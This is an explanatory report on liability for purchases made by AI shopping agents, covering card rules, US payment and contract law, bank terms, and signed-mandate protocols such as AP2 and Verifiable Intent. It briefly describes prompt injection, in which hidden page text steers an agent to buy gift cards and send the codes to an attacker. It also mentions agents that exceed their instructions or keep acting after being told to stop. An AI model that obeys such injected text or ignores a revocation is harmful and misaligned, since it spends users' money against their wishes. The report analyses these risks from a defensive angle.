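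OpenAI accepts little of the financial risk. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms state that it isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. Merchants handle refunds, and issuers handle card disputes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. The Wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards, so its users start with the stronger legal protections that credit cards carry.

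OpenAI's general service terms go further. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, they make users liable for transactions that their agents make, and require users to give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them. This resembles Visa's responsibility clause, except that these users have a contract with OpenAI, which wrote the term. That contract doesn't decide whether the card issuer must refund the user.

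American Express called the Wallet the first integration of its developer kit for agent purchases. The Wallet's announcement does not mention Agent Purchase Protection, so the protection may not apply.

OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases within a spending limit, a category or a period of time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Users would then no longer see each order before paying, and the record would show only their general instructions, so disputes over what they meant would become much more likely.

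### Who pays under the present rules

As of December 2026, neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a dispute category for agent purchases, and no network has a liability shift for agents' mistakes. Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment processor for merchants, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that "no liability shift exists yet". In September, EMVCo, which sets the standard for chip cards, published a draft framework for agent payments that does not address disputes or liability. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists the allocation of liability among the things that need to evolve.

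Under existing rules, when an agent identifies itself properly through a network programme and pays with a valid token, the issuer generally bears the fraud risk, as it does for other authenticated token payments. A merchant can't shift the risk to the issuer merely by labelling an order as an agent's.

In the table, the party that "pays first" is the one that bears the loss after the issuer has credited the cardholder and used any chargeback right it has.

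| Case | Cardholder's likely claim | Who pays first | Who may pay instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent uses a stolen card number outside any network programme | Fraud | Merchant | Issuer, if the buyer passed a 3-D Secure check |
| An attacker hijacks a registered agent that pays with a network token | Fraud | Usually the issuer | Cardholder, if Visa's clause applies and the law allows it |
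| The agent buys the wrong item within the budget | Consumer dispute | Merchant | Cardholder, if the order matched the instruction and the listing |
| The merchant never delivers | Consumer dispute | Merchant | Acquirer, if the merchant can't pay |

The first and last cases are the easiest because the agent hardly matters. If a thief gives a stolen card number to an agent, the cardholder still has the statutory caps on liability and the networks' zero-liability promise, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes. A shop that takes $400 and sends nothing owes the money whether a person or an agent placed the order.

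It is harder to say who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks the agent, for example by hiding text on a web page that tells it to buy gift cards and send the codes elsewhere. The cardholder never wanted the gift cards, but the order comes from the cardholder's own registered agent with a valid token. The token rules suggest that the issuer bears the loss, but Visa's responsibility clause, read literally, would put it on the cardholder, and Visa hasn't published an exception for hijacking. With ChatGPT Wallet, the attacker would also have to get the user to approve the purchase.

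When an agent buys the wrong item within its budget, the merchant bears the loss by default but often has a good defence. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction but books a useless ticket, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and check in bags again. The airline sold what it advertised, so a claim that the service was not as described should fail if the airline contests it. Suresh thinks merchants can often win such disputes, but each one takes time and money to fight, and a shop that sold a $30 item may prefer to refund it.

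Chargeflow points out that the same purchase can become a fraud case or a consumer dispute depending on what the cardholder says. For an authenticated token payment, the issuer generally bears the loss if the cardholder says "I never authorised this", but can try to recover it from the merchant if the cardholder says "the agent bought the wrong thing". The issuer chooses the category, so it has a financial reason to treat a vague complaint as a consumer dispute.

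Merchants also risk breaching Visa's limits on disputes, because the networks' monitoring programmes count agent disputes like any others. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6 per cent of a merchant's ordinary orders. If agents place a fifth of the merchant's orders and users dispute 6 per cent of those, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 1.68 per cent. That is above Visa's 1.5 per cent limit for merchants, although a small shop would have too few disputes for the limit to apply. No public figures show how often users dispute agent orders.

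A merchant in that position could ask the agent provider to cover the losses its agents cause. Goodwin expects large merchants to get this agreement and smaller ones to lack the bargaining power. A small shop that can't get it can protect itself by blocking agents from its checkout, but it would lose the sales they would have brought.

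## Who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing

An AI agent can follow every instruction and still buy something useless, such as the ticket in Goodwin's example, which had a connection too short to make. Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an agent for a flight to Denver on 12 June with no more than one stop, for less than $700. Three weeks before the flight, the agent buys a non-refundable $600 ticket with a one-hour connection at Newark, where the user must clear customs and recheck bags. The user doesn't look at the itinerary until the day before the flight, when a usable ticket costs $900.

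A ticket with a three-hour connection would have cost $650 when the agent booked. The user has paid $1,500, so the mistake cost $850. A full refund of the first ticket would still leave a $250 loss.

Nobody stole anything, and the airline is ready to provide the flights it advertised. The loss could stay with the user or shift to the agent provider, the airline, or the card issuer and its network.

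### The user, who chose to delegate

The user picked the agent, wrote the instructions and benefited from the time saved. Only the user knew certain details, such as how many bags they were bringing. The mistake was also easy to fix at first, because federal rules generally require airlines to let customers who book directly, at least a week before departure, either hold the fare or cancel free of charge for 24 hours. The user could have avoided the $850 loss by spending five minutes checking the itinerary on the day of booking.

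American payment law mostly favours this answer, although it was written with human helpers in mind. Under Regulation E, a debit card transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary expressly makes the consumer fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. If a cardholder lends a debit card to a brother for $50 of groceries and he spends $400, the cardholder bears all $400. The statutory caps on liability don't help, because they apply only to unauthorised transfers.

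Goodwin thinks the same rule makes users responsible to their banks for what AI agents do with their credentials. But Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. One difficulty is that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could answer that the customer gave the credentials to the agent provider, which is an organisation. That answer fails when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, and the bank would then have to argue that the software is a tool and that the customer made the payment.

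Regulation Z's test for credit cards is whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that permission, such as paying a compulsory airport tax. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent has permission. If the agent had paid $900 despite the $700 limit, it would have lacked actual authority. But the airline received valid card details and didn't know about the limit, so it could argue that the agent had apparent authority.

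Regulation E's narrower test looks kinder to a user whose agent overspends, but the exception for people who were given access takes most of that advantage away. Regulation Z's commentary leaves the question of authority to state law, but it too makes the cardholder liable when someone they gave the card to goes too far, until they notify the issuer. The likely results are therefore much the same:

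| What the agent does | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the useless $600 ticket within its instructions | Authorised | Authorised, but the user may dispute the service |
| Pays $900 despite a $700 limit | User liable | User probably liable |
| Buys again after the user withdraws permission, but before the user tells the bank | User liable | User probably liable |
| Buys again after the user tells the bank | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

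Businesses have less protection when their agents send wires or other commercial payment orders. Goodwin explains that under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

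### Whether the user can cancel the contract

Payment law determines whether the bank has to refund the user, while contract law determines whether the user owes the airline the fare. The main statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted.

Section 14 confirms that software can make a binding contract, including with other software, even if no human knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The user's agent and the airline's website can therefore form a contract for the flight while the user is asleep.

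Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction made by mistake with someone else's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. On discovering the error, the individual must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return what they received, and they must not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms. For example, a shopper who orders 11 lamps instead of one on a website with no confirmation page can cancel under this rule.

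The passenger from Lisbon probably can't undo the booking. They didn't make the mistake on the airline's website themselves, because their agent placed the order. Even if a court treated the agent's error as the user's, an airline that showed the full itinerary before taking payment gave the agent a chance to correct it. A user who types the wrong date into an agent that never asks for confirmation has a slightly better case, because they made the error while dealing with the agent provider's system. But the airline can reply that it isn't the provider and had nothing to do with the missing confirmation.

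Section 10 leaves other errors to the general law, including the law of mistake. A court seldom releases one party from a contract for its own mistake if the other party had no reason to know of it. The airline had no reason to know, because a passenger with only hand luggage who cleared passport control quickly might make the connection comfortably.

In their official comments, UETA's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool and made its user responsible for the results. But they also thought that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously and not just automatically, and they left courts free to interpret the Act accordingly.

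### What the banks have put in their contracts

Several large American banks have recently made the user's responsibility explicit. Wells Fargo's new Section 15, on AI agents, took effect on 24 November 2026. It covers roughly 70 million digital banking customers, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Under the main clause, instructions from an agent "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Customers must monitor their agents and keep them within their authority. They bear the risk even when an attacker manipulates an agent's inputs. The definition of an agent includes software with no autonomy, so Faisal thinks it could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script.

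Wells Fargo's notice of the change, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder, saying only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's. It also says customers don't need to take any action, since continuing to use online banking counts as acceptance.

Much of the new section extends to AI agents a rule that already applied to people. The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), took effect in May. It made customers responsible for everything their authorised representatives did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". Customers were therefore already responsible if a bookkeeper paid the wrong supplier, as they now are if an AI agent does.

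The duty to prove revocation goes further. A customer must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible until the bank hears about the withdrawal. If a user cancels an agent on Monday, the agent pays a $200 bill on Wednesday and the user calls the bank on Friday, the user loses the $200. Colliander cites American Banker's finding that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link liability to such proof. The bank says customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see them do it. This is a fair reason to require notice, but it doesn't address a case raised by Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, in which a customer has done everything right and can show that the agent received the order to stop, but the agent carries on anyway.

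Wells Fargo's agreement governs online and mobile banking, so it matters most for agents that log in to pay bills or move money. When an agent enters a card number on an airline's website, the separate card agreement probably matters more.

JPMorgan Chase's terms, changed on 27 October, forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all the losses, including those from actions the customer never intended. Bank of America warned its customers on the same day not to give agents their login details. Colliander reports that Citi's customers must bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their credentials or someone hacks it, and that these terms don't apply to Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens have taken similar steps. The terms at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows.

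JPMorgan has blocked agents as well as changing its terms. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). By November it was also blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given them the card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. If the Lisbon user's card came from JPMorgan and the agent had the card number, the purchase should have failed.

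The banks say they are worried about security, and there is some evidence of a problem. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away, because an agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the highest interest makes deposits more expensive, and several of these banks are building their own agents.

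*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets out an economic model of this conflict. A user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains from automation. The user might spend time setting up tasks, and the provider might adapt its software to the platform. If the platform can veto the agent at will, it can wait until the other two have invested and then demand a larger share. The user and provider expect this and invest too little. Giving the user an unconditional right to delegate removes the veto, but leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu prefer to protect access only for agents that meet verifiable standards, such as limits on their authority, records that others can audit, and a way for the user to revoke permission. They illustrate this with simulations, which they don't offer as estimates of any real dispute.

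New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, signalled in June that her department was working out how existing consumer protections should apply to agents' purchases, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on agents, including whether those policies were unfair. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers also expect litigation.

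### The agent provider, which can fix the software

A user can sensibly skip checking an itinerary, even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 bookings a month and one in 500 has a connection that the passenger can't make. At $850 each, the 40 mistakes cost users $34,000. If users spent five minutes checking each booking, and their time was worth $30 an hour, the checking would cost $50,000, which is more than it could save if bad connections are the only thing to look for.

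The provider could instead add one test that compares each connection time with the time passengers normally need at that airport. If the test cost $5,000 to build, it would pay for itself within a week. Users can't add it to the provider's software, and few would know it was missing. On these numbers, the provider is clearly the cheapest cost avoider. But if users bear the $34,000, the provider saves nothing directly by spending the $5,000, and its only reason to add the test is to protect its reputation.

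At The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The Clearing House is a payments company owned by large banks, which would gain if providers paid. In Zhang and Xu's model, a provider that doesn't bear all the costs of automation spends too little on safety, which supports the attorney's view.

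The attorney's rule would make the provider pay if the agent spent $900 despite a $700 limit. It wouldn't clearly cover the $600 ticket, because the agent exceeded no limit the user had set. American Express's promise to cover agents' errors might not cover it either, for the same reason. The user would have to argue that every request for a flight includes an unspoken condition that the passenger can catch it. Most people would agree with that condition. They would agree much less about other unspoken conditions, such as no 5 a.m. departure, no night in an airport or no airline with a poor safety record.

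Goodwin regards this dispute between user and provider as the real legal risk because the payment statutes don't resolve it. Courts would instead apply the common law and look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin expects disputes mainly over details neither side mentioned, since nobody can specify everything in advance. Providers can reduce these gaps by offering a menu of preferences, and an agent that departs from the menu has plainly malfunctioned. Providers can also write terms that leave the risk with users, as OpenAI has done.

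Providers' best reply is that they might also have to pay users who had merely changed their minds. Suppose a provider earns a 1 per cent commission, or $6 on the $600 ticket. Paying $850 for one booking in 500 would cost it an average of $1.70 a booking, which it could afford. But if claims from users who had changed their minds raised the rate to one booking in 50, the average cost would be $17. The provider would then have to raise its price or ask the user to approve every purchase. Goodwin notes that having users approve the terms before each purchase reduces the risk more effectively but makes the product less attractive.

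Some agents also have no provider that could pay. A user can run free software on a home computer, and its author may be a volunteer with no relationship to the user. A rule that makes providers pay would have to treat these cases differently, and the obvious options are to leave the loss with the user or to keep such agents out of the card system.

### The merchant, which often pays in practice

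A credit cardholder doesn't have to prove that the payment was unauthorised. The Truth in Lending Act also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate, and if it credits the cardholder, a chargeback usually puts the loss on the merchant. Regulation E gives debit cardholders no comparable right to dispute a charge over problems with the goods or services, so they depend on the networks' chargeback rules.

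Goodwin expects users to take advantage of this. An agent buys without much deliberation, which is why people use one, so they will sometimes dislike what it chose. A user who dislikes a jacket has an incentive to say that they never accepted it or that it wasn't what the shop had agreed to deliver. Regulation Z's commentary excludes disputes about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted, but the two sides may disagree about whether the consumer accepted them.

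The airline should still win a dispute over the flight, but a small shop may not find a $40 jacket worth contesting.

There is a reasonable case for putting some of these losses on merchants, because they write the listings that agents read. An airline knows which airports make arriving passengers collect their bags, and could state this in a form that software can use or decline to sell very short connections. Goodwin advises merchants to make their terms clear and, ideally, to show them to the user before the agent buys. A shop that buries "final sale" on a page the agent never opens could have prevented the dispute cheaply.

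Merchants object that they didn't choose the agent and can't see its instructions. An airline doesn't know whether a passenger booking a short connection has three suitcases or none. If it had to pay for every missed connection, it would stop selling short ones, even to passengers who want them. The merchant may also be unable to resell what the agent bought. Unlike a shop that takes back a jacket, an airline can't resell a seat after the plane has left.

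Agents can also make ordinary sales more expensive for merchants. PYMNTS reports that Stripe, a payment processor, pays for agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card. Merchants say the networks class it as a commercial card, which costs more to accept. If a normal card cost the airline 2 per cent and a commercial one 3 per cent, its fee on the ticket would rise from $12 to $18. A merchant that already pays extra for agents' orders has some reason to resent paying for the agents' mistakes as well.

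If a large merchant passes the loss to the agent provider by contract, the provider ends up paying anyway. A small hotel without such a contract would bear losses that a hotel chain had passed on, even though neither could have done more to prevent them.

### The issuer or network, which can spread the loss

A large issuer can spread the $850 over many customers. If one booking in 500 goes wrong, the average cost is $1.70 per booking, or about 0.3 per cent of a $600 ticket. Card fees already pay for similar protections. Users who knew they were covered would probably delegate more, much as limited liability helped people get used to paying by card.

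A network could also use the price it charges providers to encourage better agents. Suppose one provider's agent makes an $850 mistake once in every 500 bookings and a rival's agent makes one in every 2,000. If the network charged each provider the expected cost, the first would pay $1.70 a booking and the second about 43 cents. The first provider would save about $1.27 a booking by matching its rival. A flat charge would cover the same refunds but give neither provider a reason to improve.

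Banks worry that they will have to pay without getting any of this control. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, published *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026) after a two-day meeting of banks, card networks, AI developers, merchants, consumer advocates and regulators. It accepts that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes under the rule on people given access, but expects many to ask their banks for help and compensation anyway. It also expects customer questions to grow in proportion to transactions, so a bank that handled 10,000 questions a month would get 100,000 if agents increased purchases tenfold.

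Its other concern is that agents may stop using cards. Some technology and crypto companies are building payment systems based on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. These may cost merchants less than cards, and an agent looking for the lowest price may choose them. The user could save a few dollars on the flight but lose the right to a chargeback. PYMNTS found that 52 per cent of consumers want to choose the payment method themselves when an agent arranges a $300 purchase.

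The association thinks new legislation is unlikely in the short term and may be unnecessary. It suggests private network rules that would bind everyone involved, including the developers of agents. This would go further than the present card rules, which don't make developers pay for disputed purchases. It would also suit the association's member banks, because developers would share the losses.

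The main objection to making issuers pay is that they know little about the purchase. PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. For the Lisbon ticket, the issuer sees $600 going to an airline, which looks normal. It can't prevent the mistake or easily tell a real one from a change of mind. If it refunds both, users have less reason to write careful instructions and providers have less reason to test their software. All cardholders then bear the cost, including those who have never used an agent.

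Speakers on a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their defences for humans, not for software that uses a customer's credentials. An issuer with such defences may respond to liability by refusing all payments by agents. That would reduce mistakes, but users would also lose the purchases that agents get right.

### Prevention, insurance and what users understand

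Part of the disagreement comes from people having different mistakes in mind. The party that could prevent the loss most cheaply changes from one to the next:

| Mistake | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The user asks for 12 June but means 21 June | The user |
| The agent ignores how long customs takes | The agent provider |
| The listing hides the fact that the fare excludes bags | The merchant |
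| The agent pays $900 despite a $700 limit | The issuer or network, if it can build the limit into the token; otherwise the agent provider |

A rule that makes the same party pay for every mistake will sometimes charge the wrong one. A rule that distinguishes between mistakes would do better in principle, but for small purchases, telling them apart could cost more than it saves. Cooter and Rubin's proposal for sharing losses between banks and their customers could be adapted here. If the user bore the first $50 of the $850, they would still have some reason to open the itinerary, and the provider would bear the other $800, which would give it a reason to fix the software.

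The provider can prevent the mistake, but a large issuer is better able to absorb the losses. One faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a day, and a young provider might not survive them. The issuer's customers use agents from many providers, so a fault in one provider's agent would hurt the issuer less. The issuer could refund the user at once and then recover the money from the provider, much as it now recovers fraud losses from merchants. But if the provider failed, the issuer would bear the loss, because no acquirer is responsible for the provider's debts.

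The case for making users pay depends largely on what they understand. If they know they will pay for an agent's mistakes, they can set tighter limits, choose a better agent or do the shopping themselves. Colliander cites Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, who says that consumers approve goals, not every click. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says its data show that most people don't know what agents are. Kodali still considers it reasonable for banks to act now, while few people use agents. Expectations are easier to set before habits form, but a clause can set them only for people who have read it. Wells Fargo's customers accepted the bank's clause just by continuing to use online banking. Users would have much less reason to complain about a wrong flight if they had seen the words "if this agent books the wrong flight, you pay" before handing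 over the card.

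## Whether records can prove what the user asked for

Many card disputes depend on facts that a bank can check, such as whether the terminal read a chip or the parcel arrived. If a bank could check just as easily whether an agent had done what its user asked, the networks could write rules for agents' mistakes much like their rules for counterfeit cards. Several companies are building records for this purpose. Most of these companies rely on a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy and on what terms.

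### How a signed mandate works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures, which show whose key signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves at checkout and purchases that the agent makes alone. When the agent buys alone, the process has seven steps:

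1. The user describes the task. The agent turns it into two draft mandates, one limiting the goods and sellers it may choose and the other limiting the payment.
2. The user reads both drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary fixed code instead of a language model, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software then signs them. The signed mandates name a key that belongs to the agent, so no other agent can use them.
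3. The agent shops. Once it has filled a basket, the merchant signs the final order.
4. The agent signs two further mandates for that order. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the order that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
5. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits. If the payment fits, it releases a token.
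6. The merchant compares the order with the limits on goods and sellers. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2 splits the evidence to protect the user's privacy. The merchant gets the mandate for the goods, while the wallet and the network get the payment mandate. An issuer that sees only the payment mandate can confirm that $115 went to an approved shop, but not whether the shop sold running shoes or something else. In a dispute, someone has to combine the two mandates, and the hash proves that they belong to the same order.

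AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, how an issuer should obtain the merchant's half, or who should win the dispute. Visa requires order confirmations to remain available for 120 days, but this fills only a small part of the gap.

### Running shoes, under $120, by Friday

Suppose a user who takes size 10 gives an agent that instruction. AP2's limit on goods is a list of acceptable item numbers, and it doesn't define a limit that means "running shoes", so the agent has to search first and propose, say, three models in size 10. It also proposes two shops, a maximum payment of $119.99 and a payment date no later than Friday. The user approves all of this and goes to work.

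| What goes wrong | Can the record expose it? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $135 | Yes |
| The agent pays on Saturday | Yes |
| The agent buys from a third shop | Yes |
| The agent buys size 9 | Yes, if each size has its own item number |
| The agent pays on Thursday and the shoes arrive on Tuesday | Not as a broken limit |
| The shoes are size 10 but pinch | No |
| Another shop had a better pair for $80 | No |
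| The user wanted trail shoes but didn't say so | No |

The deadline shows how an instruction can change when it becomes a mandate. The user almost certainly meant that the shoes should arrive by Friday. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists date limits on the payment but no limits of any kind on delivery. An agent that pays on Thursday for shoes that arrive the following Tuesday therefore passes every check.

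The merchant's signed order may help. The sample order in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, for a $199 pair of gold sneakers, includes the terms "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". If the shop had also promised Friday delivery there, the user would have an ordinary complaint about late delivery. If the order listed only "Standard Shipping", the shop kept its promise and the agent stayed within its limits, but the user still doesn't have the shoes for the weekend.

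The price limit has a smaller ambiguity. A $115 pair comes to $124 with tax and delivery, and only some users would call that "under $120". The mandate settles this only because the agent chose one reading and the user signed it.

An agent can remove some of this ambiguity by asking questions. *Agents of Commerce* describes an agent using the first version of AP2 that receives a similar request for running shoes and asks the user for a size, colour and maximum price. It could also ask about width, delivery and returns. But if the user has to answer ten questions about a pair of shoes, the agent may save little effort compared with buying them in person.

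A poor choice is harder to record because the user never stated a standard for a good one. Suppose one of the three approved models has a reputation for breaking, and the agent picks it because of a prompt injection, which is text on the seller's page written to manipulate AI systems. The mandate looks the same as if the agent had picked that model without being manipulated.

AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that any agent could be an attacker, so it limits the damage an agent can do. In this example, a manipulated agent can spend at most $119.99, at one of two shops, on one of three pairs of shoes. The user might prefer that limit to a perfect record of the mistake, but the limit doesn't determine who pays for unwanted shoes.

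The limit also depends on someone counting the orders. If the agent signs for a $115 pair at each of the two shops, both orders fit the mandate and the user pays $230. AP2 forbids the agent to try again unless it has received a rejection of the first attempt. It allows wallets, networks and processors to refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require them to.

### Who writes the mandate, and who signs it

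The agent drafts the mandate, so the user signs the agent's interpretation of the request. If the agent turns "under $120" into a limit of $1,200 and the user approves it without noticing, the signed record shows the wrong limit. The signature may make the user's position worse, because the shop can produce a valid mandate that covers a $900 pair, while the user has only their memory of what they typed.

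AP2's first version partly addressed this problem with a field called "Prompt Playback", which held the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. If that text read "delivered by Friday", it would show that the delivery limit was missing. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat the task back to the user before it shops alone, but its mandates have no defined field for the text. The playback was also only the agent's account of the conversation. The user's own words would be better evidence, but keeping them would mean storing private conversations that might cover much more than the purchase.

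AP2 allows either the user or the agent provider to sign. The user signs with a credential from an outside body that merchants and banks trust. The provider shows the user the terms and then signs with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. Merchants and banks still have to trust that the provider showed the right terms and that the user agreed.

That trust matters most when the user denies giving the instruction. Under the second arrangement, the evidence against the user is the provider's signed statement that the user approved. If providers had to pay for unauthorised purchases, they would have a financial interest in saying the user approved. A liability rule should therefore give more weight to a signature from the user's device, or require the provider to keep separate evidence of the approval, such as a log of the fingerprint check.

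### How the other records compare

According to *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attests to the agent's identity and the user's authorisation. This helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from a thief's software, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong item.

Visa's shopping service avoids some of these errors by leaving the choice to the customer. *Intelligent Commerce*, Visa's guide for developers, describes a process in which the customer states what they want, the agent lists matching products, and the customer picks one before the agent pays. A customer who picked the shoes from a list can hardly complain that the agent chose badly, though the agent may have left a better pair off the list.

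Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification that works alongside AP2, defines a chain of three signed records. The first is a credential that links the user to a key on their device and lasts about a year. The user signs the second with that key to set the agent's limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third for the final purchase, and its signature lasts about five minutes. If the user approves the final basket in person, the chain needs only the first two records, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes.

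Verifiable Intent acknowledges that software can enforce little of an instruction. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, while the product's name, brand, colour and size provide "informational context". A bank's software can therefore stop a $135 payment by itself, but a person may have to read the record to notice that the shoes are blue instead of black.

At the launch, Mastercard's chief digital officer made the broader promise that everyone could use the audit trail to resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly" (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). That is plausible when the agent overspends, but much less so when the user complains that the shoes it bought pinch. The specification itself leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

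An individual's draft on the website of the IETF, the main internet standards body, points to a different gap. Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction, but they don't make it depend on the circumstances when the agent acts. Suppose the user wants the shoes for a race on Saturday, the organisers cancel the race on Wednesday, and the agent buys the shoes on Thursday. The agent has kept to every signed limit, but a human assistant who knew about the cancellation would have asked the user before buying.

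EMVCo is working on permissions that cover many purchases. Its draft framework, published on 1 September (EMVCo, 2026), proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where authorised participants could register, look up and update what a consumer has allowed. EMVCo presents it as a complement to systems such as Verifiable Intent, for cases including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget. Suppose the agent places an $80 order at each of four shops. Each shop sees an order well below $300, but the fourth takes the total to $320. A shared record would show that the agent had already spent $240. It could also reveal the duplicate pair of shoes. But a record that many companies can consult would reduce privacy, which AP2 tries to protect by showing each company as little as possible.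 No company has to adopt the framework.

| System | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Who the agent is and that the user authorised it | Whether the purchase suited the request |
| AP2 | That an order fits the signed limits | Whether the limits matched what the user meant |
| Verifiable Intent | That the amount, payee and merchant fit a chain of signed permissions | Whether the product was a good choice |
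| EMVCo's Intent Services (draft) | What the user has allowed over time, and what remains | Who pays when participants disagree |

Google and Mastercard have since handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. According to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop them for payments. The companies that decide who pays for fraud will therefore also lead the work on what counts as evidence. Merchants have a larger role in the group on how users delegate to agents, where CVS Health is a co-chair and Amazon is a vice-chair.

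### Checking the result before the money is final

RAILS, a system proposed by De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan of Evolutionairy AI, tries to check both whether an agent had permission and whether it did its job. They separate six questions that a dispute can raise: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that met the request, who caused any failure, what harm followed, and who should pay or receive what. They argue that existing payment systems assume an answer to whether the agent met the request but don't produce one.

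RAILS starts with a signed contract that states the task, the test for success and the evidence that will count. For the shoes, the contract could require size 10 and delivery by Friday, with the courier's record as proof. After the purchase, the system collects the evidence and labels each item by quality, so that a courier's receipt could count for more than the agent's own report. Several checkers then assess the evidence separately. They include simple programs that compare numbers, AI models that interpret language, and people.

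The system gives more weight to checkers that rely on better evidence, and combines their answers to decide whether the agent succeeded, who was at fault and how much anyone lost. Payment stays provisional until the decision has enough support and the appeal period has ended. This could catch the late delivery that AP2's limits miss, because the contract can include conditions about events after payment.

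RAILS formally guarantees only that no significant payment rests on evidence below the contract's minimum quality. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. A high-quality delivery receipt proves that the shoes arrived on Thursday, but not that they fit. The contract also has to turn ordinary language into precise terms, so a request that the agent misread at the start can pass every later check.

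Using an AI model as the judge doesn't remove this difficulty. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn that such judges can favour longer answers, be influenced by the order of the options and be misled by adversarial wording. They therefore treat the model's output as one piece of evidence among several. Human review is more practical for a $40,000 industrial part, one of their examples, than for a $115 pair of shoes, where half an hour of an expert's time could cost more than the refund.

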